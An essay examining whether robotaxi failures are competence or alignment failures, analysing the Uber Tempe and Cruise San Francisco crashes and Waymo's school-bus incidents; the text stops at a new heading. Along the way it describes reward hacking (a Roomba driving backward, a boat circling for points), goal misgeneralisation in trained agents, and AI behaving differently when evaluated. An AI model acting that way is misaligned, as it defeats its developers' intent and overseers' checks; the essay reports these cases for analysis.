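# Whether robotaxi safety is a competence problem rather than an alignment problem

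## What it means to call a driving failure one of competence or of alignment

A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel. Engineers call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system, or ADS. The best-known operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026.

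When a robotaxi hits something, blocks a road or breaks a traffic rule, the failure may be one of competence or of alignment. In a competence failure, the system pursues the intended aim but lacks the knowledge or skill to achieve it. In an alignment failure, it pursues, skilfully or not, an aim its developer did not intend. The same distinction applies to human drivers. A taxi driver who doesn't see a cyclist and one who sees the cyclist but is racing a colleague can cause identical crashes, but better eyesight would help only the first driver.

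The difference between competence and alignment failures matters outside the car industry because many researchers worry about future AI systems that are highly capable but pursue the wrong goals. Robotaxis have a long public record of AI acting on its own among strangers. One argument holds that it is a mistake to treat this record as evidence for or against that larger worry.

### The argument in premises

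It runs as follows.

1. Robotaxi failures come from errors of perception and planning: the car misreads the road or picks a poor manoeuvre.
2. More skill and more data correct such failures.
3. More skill and more data do not correct a failure of objective. A more capable system with the wrong aim only gets better at reaching it.
4. Therefore Waymo's safety record is evidence about reliability engineering, and weak evidence about AI systems whose objectives may diverge from what their developers intend.

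Premise 1 is a claim about crashes that documented cases can confirm or refute. Premises 2 and 3 concern how AI systems respond to further work. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that success in removing one kind of failure does not predict success in removing the other.

People tend to assume that robotaxi safety is a competence problem rather than an alignment problem, and seldom argue for it. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes a 2020 interview in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch recalled hearing many times that self-driving navigation "is not really AI safety". Critch objected that if keeping AI-driven cars from crashing does not count as AI safety, it is hard to see what does.

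A fuller version appears in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum thread from early 2020. Etzioni, a computer scientist, had listed fully self-driving cars among the warning signs that human-level AI was near, and commenters argued about whether such cars would first need some solution to AI safety. One said that the cars have clear goals, so failing to detect an object in the snow has nothing to do with value alignment. A reply suggested that writing down all of a car's goals in code is still an unsolved problem. Another said that the hard part is deciding what to do about unrecognised objects, since there will always be some and a car that brakes for all of them would be slow and frustrating to ride in.

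Further down, though, someone conceded the larger point: "Self-driving cars are not an alignment-complete problem." The term comes from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class if solving it would make it possible to solve every problem in the class. On this view, what people want from a car is complicated, but less so than what they want in general. A safe car needs reliable engineering that can handle strange situations, but it doesn't need a general theory of human values. One participant added that if cars came to need reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, their makers would have to deal with rewards that fail to capture what the makers want. Waymo now trains its driving software partly in this way.

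Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, comes closest to being a named proponent of the view that robotaxi safety is a competence problem. In comments under a post by Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, Christiano distinguished the center's work from the problem of making cars reliable. The center studies the danger that an AI will learn to report what a human would say instead of what is true, and the danger that it will recognise when it is being evaluated and behave differently afterwards. Christiano thought the first was very unlikely to be a serious problem for cars, because engineers can collect the true answers and check. Another commenter argued that cars are "just unable to drive perfectly safely" because their learned parts are not robust enough, rather than unwilling to drive safely. Neither drew the conclusion about Waymo's record, which requires a further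 step.

Casper disagreed with both. He argued that any misaligned model does bad things on some inputs, so a tool that finds such inputs should also help with cars. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* makes a similar argument, based on the claim that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT. This is weaker support than it seems, because the dispute is about why systems fail, and two systems built on the same kind of network can fail for different reasons.

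### Two definitions that disagree about the same crash

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what counts as an alignment failure, and "alignment" has no agreed meaning. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three uses. In the loosest, Task Reliability, a system is misaligned whenever its output falls short of the most competent output in any respect. Every avoidable crash is then an alignment failure, so premise 1 is false by definition. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) uses the word about as loosely. It classifies the failures of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and of the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX as "alignment failure".

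The use at the other extreme, which Jha and colleagues call Takeover Avoidance, concerns a powerful system that works towards undesirable ends and resists human control. Hardly any crash would qualify, so premise 1 becomes almost trivially true. (Their remaining use concerns harmful social trends and has little bearing on a single collision.) The argument is worth having only under a definition between these extremes, and there are two good candidates.

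Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition concerns A's motive. Suppose A goes to buy apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. Better knowledge of H's preferences would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned.

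Christiano qualified the definition in two ways that matter for cars. First, it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if it is so incapable that it cannot even recognise H or communicate with H. Second, we cannot simply infer an AI's motive from the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not go through life trying to maximise it.

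The other definition, which requires no motive, comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay calls an AI misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. Misalignment differs from an accident in that the system works as designed or commanded, and the fault lies in the design or command, because it is hard to specify an objective completely and correctly.

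Now suppose a car's engineers set the penalty for hard braking too high. A van stops short ahead. The software detects it and calculates that gentle braking will probably be enough, and the car clips the van's bumper. For Narayanan and Kapoor this is misalignment, because the software worked as designed and the design was wrong. For Christiano the case looks more like the apples example. If the penalty counts as a mistaken belief about what the engineers want, the car is aligned but ill-informed. If a penalty can't count as a belief, the warning about low-capability systems applies and the question has no good answer. A strict reader might insist that software that only minimises a penalty isn't trying to do what anyone wants, but that reading would make a thermostat misaligned too.

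The two definitions also differ in the opposite case, where engineers specify the right objective but training produces software that pursues something else. This counts as an alignment failure under Christiano's definition. Narayanan and Kapoor's first sentence covers it too, but their explanation does not, because the specified objective was correct.

A third way of distinguishing competence from alignment has the same trouble with borderline cases. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats misalignment as a matter of whether a robot should do something, as opposed to whether it could. One of its examples is a robot that grips a bag of chips forcefully and crushes the contents. This could be a competence failure, if the robot cannot control its grip, or an alignment failure, if it can grip gently but its objective gives gentleness no weight. More practice at grasping would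 not fix the alignment failure.

When judging cars, it is more useful to distinguish a badly written objective from a learned objective that diverges from the written one than to argue over which counts as an alignment failure. Making that distinction requires knowing where in the system an objective could be.

### How a robotaxi decides

Waymo's robotaxis carry cameras, which detect signs and the colours of traffic lights; lidar, which measures three-dimensional shape with laser light; and radar, which tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The software also has a detailed map. Waymo describes the map as another input, a kind of memory that lets the onboard computer use its processing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

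Driving software has three tasks: perception (working out what is around the car), prediction (what others on the road will do) and planning (what the car should do). In the early years, specialised programs handled small parts of these tasks, such as detecting pedestrians or telling when a light turned green. Waymo has since merged them into fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version in which a fast component fuses the sensor readings into objects and their properties, while a slower one, built with Google's Gemini model, supplies hints about rare scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the next lane is physically clear, the fast component registers free space, but the slow one can signal that the car should turn around. A third component uses both outputs to predict how other road users will move and propose trajectories for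 the car.

The textbook way to choose among trajectories is to give each candidate path a cost and follow the cheapest:

cost of path = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule-breaking + w₃ × delay + w₄ × discomfort

People pick the terms and the weights w, and they can also add hard rules that exclude some paths whatever the total. Mobileye, which makes driving software, has such rules. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) listed several, including not cutting in recklessly, taking care where visibility is poor, and avoiding any crash that the car can avoid without causing another. The company can also tune the same software so that a sports car drives more aggressively and a minivan puts most of its emphasis on safety, which changes the car's priorities without making it more skilful.

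Waymo relies less on hand-written formulas because a trained model proposes the trajectories. A separate validation layer then checks each proposal against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote human assistant in an operations centre, who answers or suggests a path while the software keeps driving the car.

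Written objectives appear throughout this chain, most obviously in the weights and the validation layer's limits. Perception can also involve a choice of values. Anthony and De Freitas (2019) noted in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* that developers may teach a car to prioritize detecting pedestrians over detecting parked cars. Objectives also enter during training, through the rewards and penalties that Waymo's software receives in simulation and through Waymo's Critic program, which flags undesirable driving for correction and so depends on somebody's view of what is undesirable.

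A learned goal could arise wherever training shapes behaviour, especially in the model that proposes trajectories. The more of the driving system engineers leave to training, the more places such a goal could arise. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. A pure system of that type has no list of weights for an investigator to read.

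### Four kinds of fault

The simplest failure is a perception error. The car fails to detect an object or mislabels it, and the rest of the software responds sensibly to the wrong information. The next simplest is a planning error, in which the car perceives its surroundings correctly but brakes too late or overlooks a gap it could have used.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models perception and the driving policy with separate failure rates. In its combined runs, safety depended mostly on the policy's failure rate and hardly at all on the other parameters. This is because perception was set to fail rarely, so most accidents followed a correct detection and a bad response. The result doesn't estimate how real cars fail, but Axios' *"Do no harm" is a poor standard for self-driving cars* (2018) described a similar pattern on the road. Many self-driving vehicles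 drove badly even at very low speeds, where their sensors were already good enough, which suggested that the problem was decision-making.

Both are competence failures, and premise 2 fits them. *RefineDrive* (2026) shows how such failures can be repaired. It takes a driving model that already works, runs it through training scenarios, and replays each predicted path in a simulator. It collects every case in which the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, adds corrections, retrains the model on those, and finishes with a round of reinforcement learning. This focuses training on what the model gets wrong rather than what it has mastered. But somebody still had to decide that those two outcomes were the failures worth collecting. The set would leave out a car that blocked a fire station's exit without hitting anything or leaving the drivable area.

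The third kind of fault is a specification error, in which the specified objective fails to capture what the people who wrote it wanted. The specified objective is whatever they wrote down for the system to achieve, as rules, cost functions, priorities or a reward. Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted a Roomba vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. The programmer connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba started driving backward. This is also a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a better-known case, in which a boat in a racing game circled endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never reached the finish line.

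Specification errors in cars are likely to be milder. Their makers do want speed, comfort, legality and caution, and the likely mistake is to rank or weigh two of these wrongly against each other. This kind of specification error is called a priority error. One example is the car that clipped the van because its specification penalized braking too heavily.

In the fourth kind, the specification is sound but the system learns something else from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was normally at the end of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the end coincided in training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) points out that the reward was correct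 throughout, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system trained on a correct objective stays skilful in new conditions but pursues a different goal there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the system still have the abilities needed for the intended goal and that its behaviour fit some other goal. A learned goal, in this sense, is what a trained system's behaviour aims at, and the system needs no inner desire to have one.

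One of their experiments shows what the conditions exclude. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent avoided every obstacle but followed the new bot, and was penalised repeatedly. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. Following the wrong bot counts as goal misgeneralisation, whereas getting stuck is a failure of capability. Following the wrong bot also did more damage, because a stuck agent scores around zero and an agent that capably follows a bad guide scores far below zero.

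Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe the mechanism behind premise 3. If a system plans with a biased notion of what earns reward, a better model of the world lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Improvements that would normally help may then have no effect or do harm.

But premise 3 mentions data as well as skill, and another experiment by Shah and colleagues counts against the part about data. They trained an agent to gather apples in a small grid where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was nearly always wise. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, corrected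 this behavior. More of the same data would not have helped. The right data can therefore correct a learned goal, but someone has to notice which situations are missing from the training.

### Three questions, and a box in the road

The same harm can come from any of these faults. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a Substack essay, describes a hypothetical military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them, and the child was wearing one. Better aim would help in the first case but would make the drone deadlier in the second.

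Three questions classify a driving failure as one of competence or of alignment: whether the system had the facts, whether it would have acted as intended if it had them, and whether more skill at the same objective would reduce the harm. The third question matters most, and it follows Jha and colleagues' distinction between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence. It asks about skill rather than data because of the apples and shields example.

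| Fault | Did it have the facts? | With the facts, would it have acted as intended? | Would more skill at the same objective reduce the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poor planning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Specification error | Yes | No | No, and it may add to it |
| Divergent learned goal | Yes | No | No, and it may add to it |

The last two rows match, so an investigator can tell those faults apart only by comparing the behaviour with the written objective. The Roomba that drove backward scored well on its written reward, while the agent that followed the bad guide scored terribly on its own.

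In a hypothetical crash, a robotaxi is driving at 40 miles an hour along a dark road with a van close behind it. A pale, knee-high object lies in the lane, and the car drives straight into it. The object could have been a plastic bag, but it was a cardboard box full of floor tiles, and the impact wrecks the front suspension.

Suppose the software wrongly labelled the object a bag, with near certainty. Given the right label, it would have braked or changed lanes, so better perception would have prevented the crash. This is a competence failure, and premise 1 describes it well.

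Suppose the car correctly labeled the object a box, and the planner tried to change lanes but misjudged the gap and started too late. This is also a competence failure, because a better planner with the same aim would have avoided the box.

In a third version, the software estimated a 10 per cent chance that the object was a box, which was reasonable given what the sensors could detect at that distance. The engineers had set a penalty of 10 for braking hard in front of a van, 50 for hitting a box and 0 for hitting a bag. Driving on therefore had an expected penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5, against 10 for braking, so the car drove on. If asked, the engineers would have set the penalty for hitting a box at 200. Driving on would then have had an expected penalty of 20, and the car would have braked. This is a priority error, and a better planner would not fix it, because the planner had already found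 the path with the lowest expected penalty.

However, sharper sensors would have helped, because once the software was certain there was a box, even the wrong figure of 50 would have outweighed the 10 for braking. The third question therefore has a mixed answer here, which the table does not allow for. Better perception would have hidden the bad weight without correcting it, and the weight would still have determined what the car did whenever the software remained uncertain. The fault then seems to confirm premise 2, although premise 3 was supposed to cover it.

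For the last version, suppose the engineers trained the software by reward, correctly penalising every collision, but in a simulated city where every pale, low object in the road happened to be a bag. The software learned to drive through pale, low objects. On a real road, another part of the system correctly and confidently labels one such object a box, but the car drives into it anyway. Becoming more skilled at what it learned would not stop the software from driving into boxes.

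Training on a few hundred simulated boxes might well fix the fault. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as having a capability if a little tuning brings it out, so they would take such an easy fix as a sign that the system already had the ability. By that test, some faults that engineers would ordinarily call poor planning, and fix with a small batch of examples, look like learned goals. The second and fourth rows of the table are therefore less distinct than the table suggests.

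A bystander's video would look the same in all four versions. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the software's label for the object and its confidence in that label, the paths the planner considered and the scores it gave them, and, for the last version, a record of what the software's training covered.

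## Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco: cars that misread the scene

Outsiders have records of that kind for very few crashes. The two best-documented serious ones happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, and in San Francisco in 2023, when a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian and dragged her, causing injuries. Both companies have since ended their robotaxi programs. These crashes give premise 1 its strongest support, because investigators could trace, to a fraction of a second, how the software misread the scene.

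### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own ADS struck her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The car carried no passengers, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's logs from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified Herzberg as the car approached, and where it predicted she would go.

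| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
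| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane, with the traffic |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

The car began to lose speed towards the end because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

The Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian in good time, from about 350 feet away, and the system reported no faults during the trip. But the system then failed to predict correctly where she would go.

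Uber's software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects in its class and a record of where the object had been. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the old record and started again, as if a new object had appeared. Herzberg had been crossing from left to right for several seconds, but the software ignored her earlier movement each time it reclassified her.

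Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Doing so consistently might have saved her. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's speed and direction if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The missing provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk was a competence failure, even though someone at Uber left it out and it could therefore be called a specification error. The software lacked a fact about how people behave. Its engineers had not told the car that hitting a jaywalker mattered less than hitting anyone else. Uber could easily have filled this gap, since it certainly knew that people jaywalked. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's own training course drilled operators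 with motorised dummies.

### The second in which the car did not brake

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected what it classified as a bicycle directly in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it. Choices engineers had made in advance determined how the software responded.

Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a crash required decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. If the crash was still avoidable after that second, the car braked up to those limits. If not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

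Uber told investigators that it included the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though this doesn't show that any of those cars had braked because of a false alarm. The operator was supposed to intervene during the pause, but no alert sounded when it began.

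The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these choices mattered. The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the pause started. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than it did. Removing only the pause would have achieved little, because under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Lifting the limits but keeping the pause would not have helped much either, because hard braking in the fifth of a second left after the pause would have reduced the car's speed by only about 4 mph.

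The Volvo also came with a factory-installed automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup turned it off whenever the far more sophisticated ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with the factory system on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17, mostly by slowing enough for her to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

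### How the three questions apply to Tempe

The answers differ for different parts of the car's approach. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had not correctly predicted Herzberg's path. If it had, it would very probably have acted as intended, because it changed its plan whenever another road user's predicted path crossed its own. More competent software would also have prevented the harm. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, that version identified a pedestrian at about 290 feet and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash that its engineers had been studying for months, so although the result is good evidence that they could fix this fault, it is weak evidence that the software would handle the next unfamiliar scene.

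In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected that a collision was imminent, but it held back emergency braking, as its engineers had specified. Following the same rule more skilfully would not have helped. This part of the failure was a priority error, because the design put avoiding needless hard braking ahead of reducing the force of a crash that the car could no longer avoid. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be reasonable in a system still under development, but concluded that withholding braking just because a crash was unavoidable had made the testing more dangerous.

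Still, the competence failure came first, and without it the braking rule would never have applied. The case resembles the box of floor tiles, where sharper sensors would have hidden a badly set penalty without correcting it. Uber corrected the braking rule by removing the pause, letting braking build up four times as fast, and making the car brake even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where needless braking is less of a problem than at 45 mph.

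The NTSB identified the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The agency also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. These findings are consistent with the technical account, since the software was one of several layers of protection and the agency was explaining why all of them had failed at once.

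### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Unlike Uber's car, Cruise's had no operator whose inattention could have contributed to the crash. After the crash, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator.

At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both started across the intersection. On the far side, a woman was walking over the crosswalk against the signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic in front of her. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

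She landed in the robotaxi's path 0.78 seconds before it reached her. It was doing about 19 mph and first commanded braking a quarter of a second before contact, so it had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped within two seconds, then started moving again a twentieth of a second later with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

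The software had tracked her correctly for more than half a minute. It began to lose track of her as she tumbled over the Nissan, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but it had not identified what it was.

### A false side impact

Exponent traced the dragging to an error about where the impact had occurred. Cruise's collision software looked up the last tracked positions of nearby objects to locate the impact. By then the woman was so low and so close that the car's body hid all of her from the lidar except one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

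Unlike in Tempe, classifying the pedestrian correctly would not have changed the car's response in San Francisco, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. To respond correctly, the software needed accurate data on her position.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 copies of the driving software, describes the rule that used this information. After a collision, the car either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed. The rule makes sense, because a car that has scraped another vehicle's door should get out of the way, while one that has hit a person head-on should not move. In this case, the car had hit a person head-on but pulled over because the software had recorded the impact incorrectly.

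The robotaxi moved because of another error, this one in its map. It was already in the outermost lane, where the rule allowed it to stay, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for a better place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still despite the mistake about the impact.

The software also stopped the car for the wrong reason, and the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, as quoted in The Autopian, the left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg at a different speed from the other wheels, and the car's diagnostics mistook this for a failed wheel sensor and ended the manoeuvre. A side camera had her legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

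In the dragging case, the software did not have the facts, but with them it would have acted as intended. Exponent found that the car would have made an emergency stop if the software had correctly identified the collision as frontal, and according to Cruise's recall filing, pulling over was not the response the company wanted. More skill would have prevented the harm, since Cruise said that a software update would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

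Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so in a narrow sense everything worked as designed. Narayanan and Kapoor define misalignment in almost the same words, but they mean a design with the wrong objective. At Cruise the objective was right, at least for the choice between stopping and pulling over, but the design was poor at locating a person lying against the bumper.

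### Was the rule as sensible as it looked?

Philip Koopman, who works on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, drew harsher conclusions from the same two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). His account starts several seconds before the Nissan hit the woman. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi accelerated towards her, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its learned prediction model calculated that she would be out of its way by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

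This part of Koopman's criticism is the hardest to fit into the competence reading, because the car correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave its lane in time. A better model would have made the same prediction, and the car would still have sped up. The car made no allowance for surprise, and how much speed to give up to allow for it is a question of priorities. There were signs that the problem went beyond one night. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians after two reports of crashes and two more of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

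Koopman also argues that the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented contact if it had started 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane. No driver, human or computer, can react instantly. But the Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, so the software had about two seconds to react to the first collision before it had to brake. Exponent nevertheless says in its summary that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure.

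The software did not react because it checked only whether other road users might cross the car's path. It had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether they might hit each other. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a person through such an event. Even so, the missing check was a gap in prediction and planning, and under premise 2, more work can close gaps of that kind.

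Koopman's remaining objection is to the rule itself. The car had just hit something it treated as possibly a person and had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, yet it moved off in a twentieth of a second without waiting for human input. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona to help in such situations. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, so a pause of a few seconds might have been enough for them to intervene before it moved. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation never settled exactly what they saw. But one of them recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV", according to notes from interviews that a Cruise employee conducted ten days later.

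Koopman suspects that the car did not pause because Cruise was reacting to public criticism of its cars for stopping and blocking San Francisco's streets. He cites no internal document as evidence, and much of Exponent's description of the planning software is redacted in the public version. But according to the recall filing, the car's behaviour after a collision was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption", so keeping traffic moving was at least one of the aims. If Cruise gave that aim too much weight relative to the chance of a mistake, it made the same kind of priority error as Uber.

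This shows a limit of the third question, which identifies one remedy that would have worked but doesn't rule out others. More skill would have prevented the dragging, so by that test the failure was one of competence. But a rule that made the car wait for a human after hitting a possible person would also have prevented it, without any improvement in perception. Similarly, in Tempe, braking earlier and harder would at least have made the impact far gentler. The Cruise recall filing doesn't show which remedy the company used, because the updated subsystem both detected the collision and chose the response.

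Premise 1 is right about how both cars got into trouble, but it leaves out the rules engineers had written that then made the outcome worse. In both crashes, the harmful manoeuvre, or the failure to manoeuvre, followed from such a rule. Neither investigation reported any sign of the fault that worries alignment researchers most, a learned goal that departs from the written one.

### What Cruise told regulators

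Alignment researchers also worry that an AI system might hide what it has done, but it was people at Cruise who hid information after the San Francisco crash.

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director posted on the company's internal chat that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. By the time Cruise briefed its regulators later that day, more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging. In notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, the deputy general counsel calls the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the regulators a full video rather than describe what it showed. In three of the day's meetings, including those with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. San Francisco's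 police, fire and transport agencies did see the whole video and discussed it with the company.

Cruise was less candid with the press. It showed reporters a clip that left out the dragging, and its communications team kept telling them that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, for hours after senior staff knew this was false. The first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Koopman points out that a deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft that didn't mention it. A second report, filed on 11 October, left it out too. Fortune (2024), citing documents that Bloomberg News had reviewed, reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

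Whether this was deliberate is still debatable. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its lawyers had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

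The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department said in part that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at their first meeting. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

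The car's cameras filmed the whole incident, but the first clips it transmitted ended too early to show the dragging. When staff began to offload the data, the system automatically gave the collision footage priority. The complete 45-second video was available inside Cruise at 2:14 a.m., several hours before the company first met with any official.

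## Waymo's cars that passed stopped school buses

The Uber and Cruise cars did harm after their software got a person's path or position wrong. By contrast, Waymo said that in the autumn of 2025 its cars detected stopped school buses, stopped or began to stop for them, and then drove past while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo reported no collisions. But this case is harder to explain as a competence problem than either crash, because Waymo fixed it by changing which of two aims came first.

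An American school bus has flashing red lights and a hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, that swings out while children get on or off. Passing a bus while its lights are flashing and its stop arm is out is illegal in all 50 states, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*. In Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past the extended stop arm while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

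### Why the cars set off again

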